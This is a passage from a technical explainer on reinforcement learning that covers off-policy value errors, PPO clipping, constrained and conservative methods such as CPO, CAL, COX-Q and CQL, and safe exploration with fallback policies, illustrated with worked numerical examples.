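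Because of this delay, the agent also takes longer to lower the values of states that lead to a hazard. In the two-state example, a target network slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. If the agent updates only the first state and w settles between refreshes, each refresh multiplies w by 1.98. After ten refreshes, w is over 900 times its starting value. Target networks had worked in practice in DQN, but the theory had lagged behind. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) examines that theory for linear methods.

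Kim and colleagues fix the length of each weight vector in the network and limit the size of its internal signals and gradients, so that an unfamiliar input is less likely to produce an enormous estimate. In their tests, training became more stable as they added these changes one by one.

### Clipping the ratio in PPO

Even PPO reuses data a little. The ratio of new to old action probabilities starts at 1, but after the first of the 20 updates in the table above, the policy has already moved away from the one that collected the batch. PPO limits the resulting error by maximising

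$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A)\big]$$

Here ρ is the one-step ratio, and A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average. The limits of 0.8 and 1.2 match Sabatini and colleagues' clip range of 0.2.

If an action went well (A > 0), the agent gains nothing from raising its probability beyond 1.2 times the old value. If the action went badly, the agent gains nothing from lowering its probability below 0.8 times the old value. Samples past these points stop contributing to the update. Clipping doesn't strictly bound the policy, since other samples can still push these probabilities further. Sabatini and colleagues' PPO also adjusts its learning rate to keep successive policies close.

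The same limit slows the unlearning of dangerous actions. If a policy steps over the cliff with probability 0.025, learning from a fall can favour lowering this to 0.02, but going lower in that iteration brings no further gain in the objective. At that pace, reducing the probability to a tenth would take about ten iterations, each with new falls to learn from. A network that generalises between similar cells may be faster. The delay hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real robot it would be a reason to block such actions by other means.

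### Mixing fresh and replayed gradients

An agent can also compute one policy gradient from fresh data and another from its replay buffer, and combine them:

$$g = (1-m)\,g_{\text{fresh}} + m\,g_{\text{replay}}$$

At m = 0 the method is on-policy, and at m = 1 it relies entirely on the buffer. The gradient from fresh data is noisy because each batch is small. The gradient from replayed data is less noisy, but it is biased if the value estimates are wrong or the stored states are no longer typical.

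Suppose the fresh gradient has variance V and no bias, and the replayed gradient has bias B and negligible variance. The expected squared error of the mixture is (1 − m)²V + m²B², which is lowest at

$$m = \frac{V}{V + B^2}$$

With V = 4 and B = 1, the best mixture takes 80% from the buffer and has an error of 0.8, compared with 4 for fresh data alone and 1 for replayed data alone. With ten times as much fresh data, V falls to 0.4 and the best m is about 0.29. The designer can estimate V from the spread between batches but doesn't know B, so m has to be tuned in practice. Starting with a low m is safer, because more fresh data reduces variance, but a designer may never notice a bias.

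### What to monitor and what to change first

A designer should first check how the buffer records the ends of episodes. Simulations often stop an episode because time has run out, and an agent that treats this as a real ending learns as if no rewards or penalties would have followed. In the warehouse, where the robot loses a point at every step, it would then learn to treat a timeout as a way to avoid losing more points. Sabatini and colleagues store the state just before the reset and recompute its value at every replay. If they stored a precomputed value instead, the agent would learn from an outdated estimate.

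The designer should next check whether the value estimates are possible. If rewards never exceed 1 and γ = 0.99, any estimate above 100 is wrong. On the cliff, no route takes fewer than 13 steps, so an estimate above −13 at the start must be too high. A possible estimate can still be wrong, so the designer should also compare predicted values with returns from new episodes under the policy being evaluated, with exploration on only if that policy includes it.

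If the estimates are too high, the Atari results suggest first adding a target network and double Q-learning, then using longer returns, and then reducing any prioritisation. Larger networks scored better but made Q-learning less stable, with 67% of runs soft-diverging compared with 53% for small networks. Agents that make many updates per new transition may need more protection against overestimation. Wu trains a group of value networks and uses only the lowest few estimates. On simulated robots, this method's scores averaged 2.9 times SAC's early in training and 1.26 times SAC's late in training.

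For methods that use importance ratios, the designer should track the average ratio, the largest ratio, the share of ratios that the algorithm truncates, and the effective sample size. No single threshold suits every task, but the effective sample size can be compared with a number of fresh trajectories. If a batch of 1,000 trajectories has an effective size of 30, its average is about as noisy as one from 30 fresh trajectories, and the designer can judge whether 30 would be enough. If not, the designer can first try shortening the corrected returns and using less old data. In PPO, making fewer passes over each batch or lowering the learning rate has the same effect.

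But a smaller buffer isn't always better. Kim and colleagues found that performance improved as the buffer grew to 10 million transitions, because smaller buffers lost rare but important experience. With 50 million, learning slowed because the agent rarely sampled recent data, though its final performance was slightly higher. For a robot, the rare experiences may include its few falls. A designer who shrinks the buffer should keep those experiences and correct for their being overrepresented.

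On a physical machine, the last policy that passed these checks can stay in control while the designer repairs the value estimates. An off-policy learner can keep training on the data this policy collects, whereas with PPO the new policy would have to run the machine to collect usable data.

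## Can harm during learning be kept under a limit?

Reusing old data reduces the number of trials an agent needs, but it doesn't limit the harm those trials do. To control harm directly, a designer can penalise it in the reward, use an objective that accounts for risk, or measure harm separately and set a limit on it. Most methods that enforce a limit are on-policy, because the simplest way to find out how much harm a policy does is to run it. But these methods need a lot of data, so they can do more total harm than an off-policy method that sometimes exceeds the limit.

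### Penalties, risk measures and limits

These approaches can lead to different choices even in a simple task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses a maze with two routes to the goal. A guard sometimes stands on the short route, and the agent can't tell in advance when. Passing that spot incurs a cost of 20 if the guard is present and 2 otherwise. The long route always has a cost of 4.

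If the guard is present 15% of the time, the average cost of the short route is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7. At 10% it is 3.8. Suppose the short route also earns 7 more in reward because it saves seven steps. The agent's choice then depends on the designer's rule:

| Rule | Guard present 15% of the time | Guard present 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise reward minus 5 × cost | short | short |
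| Maximise reward minus 20 × cost | long | short |
| Keep the average cost at or below 5 | short | short |
| Keep the average of the worst 5% of trips at or below 5 | long | long |
| Keep the worst possible cost at or below 5 | long | long |

At 10%, the short route has a lower average cost than the long one, so no penalty on cost, however large, will make the agent take the long route. A designer whose priority is to avoid meeting the guard needs a rule that depends on more than average cost.

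The fourth rule uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean of the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%. It is stricter than requiring 95% of trips to stay within the limit. If the guard were present on only 4% of trips, 96% of trips would have a cost below 5, but the worst 5% would still average 16.4.

A limit on the worst possible outcome is even stricter, and an agent often can't meet it while exploring. An ε-greedy agent on the cliff grid might fall whichever route it takes, so such a limit would rule out every route. Variance alone is a poor measure of harm, because a route that always gives a return of −50 has zero variance.

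### A separate cost with a limit

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step of an ordinary decision process, such as 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a limit d on the expected total cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where J_R(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected discounted cost. There can also be several costs, each with its own limit.

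In the warehouse, the designer could set d at 0.01 falls per trip. At ε = 0.1 the robot falls on about 18% of trips past the stairwell, so it could take that route on at most about one trip in 18, however many steps it saved. The designer no longer has to decide how many steps a fall is worth. However, the limit applies to the average, so each of those stairwell trips is as dangerous as before.

It is difficult to find a fixed penalty that keeps cost near a chosen level. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost when it left a narrower safe zone. The robot incurred very high costs when the penalty coefficient was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

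### Learning the size of the penalty

The usual solution is to let the agent adjust the penalty as it learns. It chooses a policy to maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

and then updates the cost multiplier λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d))$$

C is the agent's current estimate of J_C. The penalty λ grows when C is above the limit and shrinks towards zero when C is below it. In the warehouse, λ would hover around the value at which the two routes are equally good, a little above 70. The robot would prefer the stairwell when λ was below that value and the corridor when it was above, so it would meet the limit by alternating between them.

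Suppose the cost limit d is 10, the step size η is 0.01, the penalty weight λ is 0.5, and the current policy's true cost is 25. With an accurate cost estimate, λ rises to 0.65. If the agent instead estimates the cost at 8, λ falls to 0.48. If the estimate stays at 8, λ reaches zero after 25 updates, and the agent then ignores cost even though its true cost is two and a half times the limit.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why errors in estimated cost matter more than errors in estimated reward. An agent can improve even with very inaccurate reward estimates, as long as they rank the actions correctly. But it compares its cost estimate with a fixed limit, so when the cost is near that limit, even a small error can move λ in the wrong direction.

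Accurate estimates don't prevent all violations either, because λ grows only when the agent exceeds the limit. Adding up the updates over training gives

$$\sum_k (C_k - d) \le \frac{\lambda_{\text{final}} - \lambda_{\text{initial}}}{\eta}$$

The two sides are equal if λ never has to stop at zero. If λ starts at 0, needs to reach 2 and has a step size of 0.01, the agent must exceed the limit by a net total of 200 over all updates. At a true cost of 25, this takes about 13 updates. A larger step size reduces the excess but makes λ more likely to overshoot and oscillate.

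A designer can start with a high λ instead. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting value of 1,000 on their simplest robot, which kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the reward. They also point out that λ may be too low again by the time the agent learns something new. Their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, and its cost then rose sharply.

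### Why most constrained methods are on-policy

An on-policy agent can estimate C by averaging the costs of its latest episodes, because the policy that produced them is the one subject to the limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) gives this match between behaviour and target policy as the reason most existing methods are on-policy. An off-policy agent has to estimate a policy's cost from data that other policies produced.

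However, even an on-policy agent has to predict the cost of its next policy before running it, which is a small off-policy problem. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep that problem manageable. CPO predicts the next policy's cost from data that the current policy π_k has just collected:

$$J_C(\pi) \approx J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\ a \sim \pi}[A_C(s,a)]$$

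A_C is the cost advantage, the extra cost of taking an action compared with following the current policy. Suppose the current cost is 8, the limit is 10 and γ = 0.9. If the new policy's actions have an average cost advantage of 0.1, the predicted cost is 8 + 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and the agent may adopt the policy. If the average is 0.3, the predicted cost is 11, which is over the limit, so the agent may not adopt it.

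This prediction uses the states that the current policy visits, so it can miss danger in states that only the new policy would reach. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that such predictions have the correct value and slope at the current policy, so they are reliable only for small policy changes. CPO therefore also limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities in each update.

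Each round of CPO has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record rewards and costs.
2. Find the update that promises the most reward within the limits on cost and policy change.
3. Shrink that update until the predicted cost, recalculated from the recorded data, is within the limit.
4. If no permitted update would satisfy the cost limit, use the round only to reduce cost.

Achiam and colleagues proved that an update from a policy within the limit can lead to a cost of at most

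$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where κ is the limit on policy change and M is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With κ = 0.01 and M = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 1.3 at γ = 0.9 but 140 at γ = 0.99. With a cost limit of 10, the second figure guarantees very little.

The better evidence for CPO comes from experiments. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept cost close to the limit throughout training, while the multiplier method often reduced cost too much or too little. Most of these tasks also included a safety margin, made by adding the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost. If the starting policy is already over the limit, a designer can't rely on the bound, and the agent will do excess harm while it recovers.

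### Why off-policy agents underestimate cost

An off-policy agent usually estimates cost with a critic network trained on a replay buffer. When the agent looks for low-cost actions, it tends to pick those whose cost the critic has underestimated, just as Q-learning tends to pick actions whose reward it has overestimated. If four actions each have a true cost of 10 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3, the lowest estimate will average about 6.9. Bootstrapping then spreads this error to the estimates for earlier states.

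Wu and colleagues tested this with SAC and an ordinary multiplier. They compared the critic's predictions with the average cost in 100 test episodes and found that the agent severely underestimated cost and often exceeded the limit. According to *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), these errors are most harmful in high-cost regions, where actions with high rewards can look safe even though they break the limit. The paper's method stores examples of such regions and adds a cost near them. Li and colleagues note that the original version of this method is on-policy, so a learned cost critic can cause problems in on-policy learning too.

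Differences in scale can magnify the problem. A critic predicts discounted cost, while designers usually set a limit per episode. Li and colleagues convert one to the other using

$$d = d_{\text{episode}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

where T is the length of the episode. In their navigation tasks, with T = 400 and γ = 0.975, a limit of 10 per episode becomes a limit of about 1 for the critic. An error of only 0.3 in the critic's output is then equivalent to 3 units of cost per episode. The conversion also assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode.

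Off-policy agents can give cost too much weight as well as too little. In *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023) tested two standard off-policy methods on 24 navigation set-ups that subtracted costs directly from the reward. The agents typically earned high reward only when the penalties were close to zero. Otherwise, they tended to give cost more weight than the researchers' own method did. Resetting the networks periodically helped, but the researchers warn against it where cumulative cost matters.

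### Conservative cost estimates

Wu and colleagues' method, called CAL, trains four to six cost critics and uses their average plus a margin for disagreement:

$$\hat{C} = \text{mean} + k \cdot \text{standard deviation}$$

Suppose four critics estimate the cost at 5, 7, 9 and 11. Their mean is 8 and their standard deviation is about 2.2. At k = 0.5, the value used in most of CAL's tests, the estimate is 9.1, which is below a limit of 10, so λ falls. At k = 1, the estimate is 10.2 and λ rises.

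As the critics train on more data, their estimates get closer together, so the margin shrinks and the agent can use more of its permitted cost. With k set to 0, the agent exceeded the limit much more often and never learned an acceptable policy on two of the tasks. The agent earned less reward when k was too high.

CAL also makes the penalty respond immediately to the latest estimate. The policy update replaces λ with

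$$\tilde{\lambda} = \max(0,\ \lambda + w\,(\hat{C} - d))$$

With λ = 0.5, w = 0.1 and an estimate of 15, the penalty immediately rises to 1.0. The ordinary update with η = 0.01 would need ten rounds to raise it that far. If the estimate then falls to 7, the penalty drops to 0.2, so the agent doesn't keep giving up reward to reduce a cost that is already low. Without this correction, both reward and cost oscillated severely.

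Worst-case soft actor-critic learns the distribution of costs instead of only the average, and applies the limit to the distribution's CVaR. This protects against rare disasters, but it can make the agent too cautious to find a good policy. In the guarded maze, the agent learned the long route in six of ten runs when the guard was present 15% of the time, and in three of ten at 10%. The long route costs 4 and the limit was 5, so overestimating its cost by slightly more than 1 makes it appear to exceed the limit.

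ORAC, the maze paper's own method, explores optimistically to counter this caution. It learned the long route in all ten runs at 15% and in eight of ten at 10%. But according to the paper, ORAC aims for a safe policy at deployment and doesn't guarantee safe exploration.

### Limiting the cost of exploration

An off-policy agent can learn a target policy that satisfies the limit while its exploratory policy exceeds it. Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, is designed to keep the exploratory policy within the limit too. It shifts the agent's average action in a promising direction before adding the usual random noise, using estimated harm to set the direction and size of the shift.

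If the estimated cost is within the limit, the agent explores in the direction that most increases estimated reward. If the cost is above the limit, the agent subtracts the cost gradient, weighted by λ, from the reward gradient. It then corrects the result so that exploring in that direction neither lowers estimated reward nor raises estimated cost.

Suppose a car is over its cost limit and λ = 1. A unit of acceleration increases estimated reward by 3 and cost by 1. A unit of steering away from an obstacle leaves reward unchanged and reduces cost by 1. Subtracting the cost gradient from the reward gradient gives a direction with 2 units of acceleration and 1 of steering, which would raise reward by 6 but also raise cost by 1. If the policy has equal noise in both controls, COX-Q changes the direction to 1.5 units of each. Reward then rises by 4.5 and cost stays the same.

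The agent next decides how far to shift its action in the chosen direction. If its estimated cost is 8, the limit is 10 and each unit of shift adds 0.5 to that cost, it can shift the action by at most 4 units, even if its usual maximum is 6. If the estimated cost is already over the limit and the chosen direction would increase the average estimated cost, the agent doesn't shift its action. COX-Q can also reduce the maximum shift when recent recorded costs are above the limit.

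This protection depends on accurate cost estimates. If the true cost is 25 and the critics estimate 8, the agent will still act as if it has room to explore. To reduce this risk, COX-Q learns many points of the cost distribution and can discard the lowest predictions. But Li and colleagues warn that the method doesn't control cost effectively early in training, when the critics have little data.

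In Li and colleagues' velocity tests, which assigned a cost when robots moved too fast, COX-Q kept training cost near or below the limit. The paper gives this limit as 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix, so it is unclear how demanding the test was. In navigation tasks with sparse costs, the agent underestimated cost early on and exceeded the limit in both training and testing. The directions for reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases in these tasks, so the new exploration rule made little difference. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation was the main bottleneck.

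### A test in simulated driving

Li and colleagues also tested COX-Q in simulated traffic, where a car had to overtake on a highway or turn at junctions without traffic lights. The car earned reward for distance travelled and a bonus for reaching its goal. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurred a cost of 10 and ended the episode. The cost limit was 0.01 per episode. The agent would always exceed this limit while learning, so the researchers turned off the adjustment of the maximum exploration distance.

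Every method trained for 512,000 steps and then drove 2,000 test trips. The results for the intersection were:

| Method | Collisions and road departures in training | Test collisions | Average test cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy PPO with a multiplier | 4,969 | 183 | 1.07 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 1,755 | 33 | 0.27 |
| CAL | 739 | 23 | 0.12 |
| ORAC variant | 3,589 | 18 | 0.10 |
| COX-Q | 1,123 | 12 | 0.07 |

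(The training counts leave out the first 5,120 steps. The average costs are calculated from the number of collisions, road departures and rule violations in the test trips.)

No method met the limit of 0.01. COX-Q came closest, but its average cost was seven times the limit. With a cost of 10 per accident, the limit allows one accident per 1,000 trips. To be 95% confident of meeting it, a designer would need about 3,000 trips in a row without an accident. If every trip lasted the maximum 240 steps, the whole training run would contain only about 2,100 trips, which helps explain why rare costs are hard to learn from.

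COX-Q had the fewest test collisions at the intersection, but CAL did less harm during training. COX-Q had 384 more collisions and road departures than CAL in training, then 10 fewer in 2,000 test trips. At that rate, COX-Q would need about 77,000 trips after training to make up the difference. This assumes both methods are deployed unchanged.

Li and colleagues trained each method only once, with the same random seed, so another seed could change the order. Even ignoring differences between seeds, the gap between 23 and 12 test collisions is slightly less than two standard deviations. The differences during training are much larger. CAL also had the fewest unsafe events during training in the other two driving tasks, although its lead over COX-Q there was only about 7%.

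A policy can also have few collisions and still perform poorly. In the overtaking task, the ORAC variant had 97 collisions and COX-Q had 99, but the ORAC variant ran out of time on 887 of its 2,000 trips, while COX-Q never ran out of time.

The choice of penalties affected what the car learned. When Li and colleagues penalized leaving the road less than colliding, the car sometimes drove off the road instead of learning to avoid the other vehicle. When they let episodes continue after an accident, the replay buffer filled with useless data from cars that were already off the road.

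### Harm per step and total harm

A limit on cost per episode doesn't limit the harm done over a whole training run. That total depends on how long training takes:

$$\text{total harm} = \text{average harm per step} \times \text{number of steps}$$

Suppose the limit is 10 units of harm per episode of 400 steps. An on-policy agent that stays exactly at the limit for 5 million steps completes 12,500 episodes and does 125,000 units of harm in total. An off-policy agent that averages twice the limit but needs only 200,000 steps completes 500 episodes and does 10,000 units in total, less than a tenth as much.

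Wu and colleagues used similar training lengths in their comparison. CAL trained for between 100,000 and 500,000 steps, while the on-policy methods trained for 5 million. CAL reached comparable rewards with far fewer violations during training. However, the researchers chose 5 million steps to show the on-policy methods' final performance, and some of those methods may have reached a good policy sooner. CAL also made up to 40 updates per step, so it saved data by using more computation.

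The driving test provides some independent evidence for CAL, since Li and colleagues were proposing a competing method. They ran CAL with one update per step because more updates made it too cautious when costs were sparse. Every method trained for the same number of steps, so the test compares harm per step, not how many steps each method needs. The on-policy agent did the most harm per step and was still the worst driver at the end, so in this case it had no safety advantage to offset its need for more data.

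*OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, reports results for three off-policy methods with ordinary multipliers on six velocity tasks. Six of the 18 average costs exceeded 25, the limit that Li and colleagues cite for such tasks. The highest was 63, and results often varied widely between runs. This supports the concern that off-policy methods exceed their limits, but the figures are costs per episode, so they don't show which methods do the least harm over a full training run.

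Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a real advertising platform, where the policy could change only once a week and each advertiser had a minimum return on its spending. The platform collected 204.8 million bidding records over four weeks. CAL brought in the most payments every week, and its violation rate fell from about 31% to 17%, while the other methods ended between about 19% and 23%. Even the best method was still breaking a large share of its constraints after a month, though the harm here was financial.

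A designer can catch some of these failures by comparing the critic's predicted cost with the costs recorded in recent episodes. If the critic predicts 8 while the latest episodes average 25, the agent should use the recorded figure to update λ until the critic improves. The comparison works less well for rare accidents, because a few hundred episodes may contain none.

Total harm can be a misleading measure, because a hundred scratches and one death may add up to the same number. A designer may also have to keep every trip within a limit, however soon training ends. Where harms can be added together, the designer can set a limit for the whole run and derive the limit per trip from it. If 50 falls in the warehouse are acceptable and training is expected to take 5,000 trips, the limit is 0.01 falls per trip. If training will take 10,000 trips, the designer has to halve that limit or return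 control to a known safe policy after the 50th fall.

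## Can an agent improve on a safe policy without entering unsafe states?

A cost limit still permits some harm while the agent learns. Many machines already have a policy that avoids harm, such as a conventional controller or a careful human driver, and a designer may want to improve on it without a dangerous training period. Off-policy learning lets the agent train on the safe policy's records without acting, or try new actions within bounds that the safe policy helps to set.

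An agent can learn a much better policy from records of a mediocre one. Suppose a safe policy passes ten junctions on each trip and picks at random between two harmless options at each. It takes the best route on one trip in 1,024 on average. But each option appears in about half of the records, so an agent can use them to work out which option is better at every junction and then take the best route every time.

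### Why untried actions look good

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records. The main difficulty is that the agent has to estimate the value of actions that the records don't contain.

Suppose a safe policy has crossed the cliff grid thousands of times without stepping off, and Q-learning trains on these records with all its estimates starting at 0. The estimates for recorded actions fall below zero because every step loses a point. The estimates for stepping into the cliff stay at 0 because the records contain no such step, so they are the highest in their cells. They also distort the targets for other actions, so a step to the right along the edge has a target of −1 + 0 = −1 instead of the correct −11 from the earlier example. After training, the greedy policy steps into the cliff on its first action, because the cliff begins immediately to the right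 of the start.

An agent that could act would make this mistake, receive −100 and lower the estimate, but an offline agent never gets that reward. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that data without unsafe transitions contain no signal that separates risky actions from safe ones. With a neural network, the value of an untried action depends on how the network generalises from recorded actions. Some of these values will be too high, and the maximum in Q-learning's target selects them. Importance weighting can't help because it requires data that include the untried actions.

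### Conservative value learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2020, lowers the estimates of actions that the records don't support. Besides the usual squared error, the agent minimises a penalty in each recorded state:

$$\beta\,\Big[\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) \;-\; \sum_a b(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Here b(a|s) is the fraction of visits to state s in which the behaviour policy took action a, and β weights the penalty. The first term is close to the highest estimate in the state, so minimising it lowers high estimates. The second term raises the estimates of recorded actions in proportion to how often they occur.

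For a recorded action, the penalty and the ordinary error balance at

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \beta\left(\frac{m(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where m(a|s) is exp Q(s,a) divided by the sum of that quantity over all actions. An action loses value if the estimates favour it more than the behaviour policy did. Suppose the warehouse records contain 95% corridor trips with an average return of −20 and 5% stairwell trips with an average of −10. At β = 1 the estimates settle at about −19.5 for the corridor and −19.4 for the stairwell, so the ten-point difference has almost disappeared. At β = 2 the corridor is ahead by about 0.8 points. An untried action has no recorded results to hold its estimate up, so the estimate keeps falling until it is far below the others.

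Other offline methods restrict the policy more directly. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only actions that a model of the behaviour policy would generate. TD3+BC rewards the agent for imitating the recorded actions, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions. Lim and colleagues point out that these restrictions don't guarantee safety. They keep the agent near its data, so if the recorded drivers often cut corners, the agent will probably do the same. They also treat all unfamiliar actions alike, whether the action is a step over an edge or a better route that nobody took.

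### Keeping the old action where data are few

In the form above, CQL's correction depends on an action's share of the records, not on the number of trials. Five stairwell trips out of 100 get the same correction as 200 out of 4,000, although the larger set is far better evidence. Safe policy improvement with a baseline uses the counts. The designer sets a minimum number of trials, and in each state, any action with fewer trials keeps its probability under the old policy (the baseline). The agent gives the remaining probability to the best-rated action that has enough trials.

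Suppose the old warehouse policy takes the corridor on 95% of trips and the stairwell on 5%. Even without random actions, a cart sometimes slips on the stairwell route and falls. The minimum is 200 trials.

| Records | Stairwell trips | Falls | Average stairwell return | Choice by average return alone | Choice with the baseline rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trips | 5 | 0 | −10 | always stairwell | unchanged, 95% corridor |
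| 4,000 trips | 200 | 30 | about −25 | always corridor | always corridor |
| 4,000 trips | 200 | 4 | about −12 | always stairwell | always stairwell |

If carts fall on 15% of stairwell trips, there is a 44% chance that five trips will include no fall. In that case, an agent that relied on the averages in the first row would switch permanently to a route with a value of about −25. The baseline rule would keep it at about −20.

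The minimum of 200 comes from the spread of the returns, which lie between about −110 and −10. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 185 trips are enough to estimate the true average to within 10 points with 95% confidence. With five trips, the margin is about 61 points. In a task with many decisions, errors in later states add to errors in earlier ones, so the same assurance requires more data. The resulting guarantee is that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most a stated margin.

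"Worse" here refers only to return. In the last row, the new policy improves the return from about −19.6 to −12, but the robot falls on 20 trips in 1,000, up from 1 in 1,000 under the old policy. A designer can prevent this with a separate limit on falls, set at the old policy's rate. The guarantee fails if the warehouse has changed since the records were collected.

No method can show from records alone that an action nobody tried is better. Records without any stairwell trips are as consistent with a safe stairwell route as with one where every trip ends in a fall. To tell the two apart, the agent needs outside information, such as a floor plan, or an assumption that new places resemble familiar ones. A few trips without a fall don't show that the route is safe either, because after n such trips the 95% upper confidence limit on the fall rate is about 3/n, or 1.5% after 200 trips.

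### Exploring only where return is likely

An agent has to take some untried actions to learn about them, and the designer has to decide which are acceptable. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, allow the agent to explore only states from which it can probably return. Earlier guarantees for exploration mostly assumed ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption is false for a helicopter, which can't recover from a crash.

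The designer chooses a safety level, such as 0.8. The agent may follow an exploratory policy if a return policy would bring it home with at least that probability when someone recalls the agent. To calculate this probability, the agent needs a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each way the environment might work. It updates the belief after every observation.

Their grid example has squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares when it enters a new one. It considers all five heights equally likely for squares it hasn't seen. In one layout, whether the agent can return after moving east depends on the height of the unseen square south of the start. Only one of the five possible heights would block the return, so the move is safe with probability 0.8. The agent doesn't move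 east at a safety level of 1, even though there is much more to discover there, but it does if the level is low enough.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that the rule has to apply to whole policies, because the same action can be part of a safe plan or an unsafe one. In the warehouse, a robot that acts at random 10% of the time has an 82% chance of surviving one passage beside the stairwell and a 67% chance of surviving two. At a safety level of 0.8, the robot may therefore pass the stairwell once but not twice.

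The agent also needs a single return plan that works across the possibilities. Suppose there are two equally likely maps, and the way home is up in one and left in the other. The agent knows that a way home exists, but not which direction it is. Averaging the maps would hide such problems. If a door is equally likely to be permanently open or permanently locked, the average model contains a door that opens on half of all attempts, so an agent planning with this model would expect to get through after a few tries.

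Deciding whether a permitted policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm checks a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It uses the average model but lowers its estimate of the chance of returning wherever the model is uncertain. It first finds the best policy for returning from every state, then the most informative exploratory policy that meets the safety level. The agent takes one action, updates its belief and plans again. Lowering the estimate can make the algorithm too cautious. In the 0.8 example, it treats a 20% risk of failure as about 40%, so it would reject the move at a safety level of 0.8.

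They tested the algorithm on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, with heights based on satellite measurements. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table gives the reduction in the rover's uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) after 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
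|---|---|---|
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Even the strictest feasible safety level more than doubled what the rover learned. Beyond that, more safety meant less exploration. The rover learned by far the most at a level of 0.70, which accepts up to a 30% chance of losing it, and could do no useful exploration at a level of 1. A rover that used the average model without the deduction did as badly at 0.98 as one with no constraint.

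The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the belief. The rover's belief covered the height of the ground but not, for example, sand that looks firm and traps wheels. If such sand is common, the true chance of return is lower than the calculated one, and the error may become apparent only when the rover gets stuck. Being able to return also doesn't rule out other harm, since a robot could damage a shelf and still drive home. The framework allows further constraints, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a region that the designer considers safe.

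### Handing over to a known safe policy

An agent that already has a safe policy can fall back on it while exploring. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this with an algorithm called SOOPER. The safe policy may come from a simulator or from offline data, and it can be slow and overcautious. The agent follows its newer policy as long as it could still switch to the safe one without exceeding the cost limit d.

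At each step t, the agent adds the discounted cost so far, C_t, to a pessimistic forecast of what is still to come. It takes its chosen action only if

$$C_t + \gamma^t\,\hat{C}(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The forecast Ĉ is the expected cost of taking this action and then following the safe policy. The agent computes it with its learned model of the environment, adding a penalty for every step on which the model is uncertain. If the sum reaches d, the safe policy acts instead.

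Suppose a car has a cost limit of 10 and has accumulated a cost of 4 after 50 steps, with γ = 0.99. Taking a bend fast has an expected future cost of 7 and an uncertainty charge of 5. Since γ⁵⁰ is about 0.605, the total is 4 + 0.605 × 12, or about 11.3. This exceeds the limit, so the safe policy takes over and the car takes the bend slowly. After more driving, the uncertainty charge falls to 2 and the total to about 9.4, so the agent may take the bend fast. The set of permitted behaviour grows as the model improves, even though the limit stays the same.

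The agent improves its policy mainly inside its learned model, where accidents do no damage. A simulated run ends where the agent would hand over to the safe policy on the real machine, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid hand-overs when it can do better alone. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will later allow it more freedom.

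Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. They also prove that the average shortfall from the best permitted policy shrinks towards zero. The proofs assume that the environment changes smoothly, with known bounds on how fast, and that the true environment lies within the model's uncertainty range. The safe policy must also keep the expected cost low enough from every state, including states it would never reach on its own. A braking controller tested at walking pace may not meet this condition if it takes over a car travelling at three times that speed.

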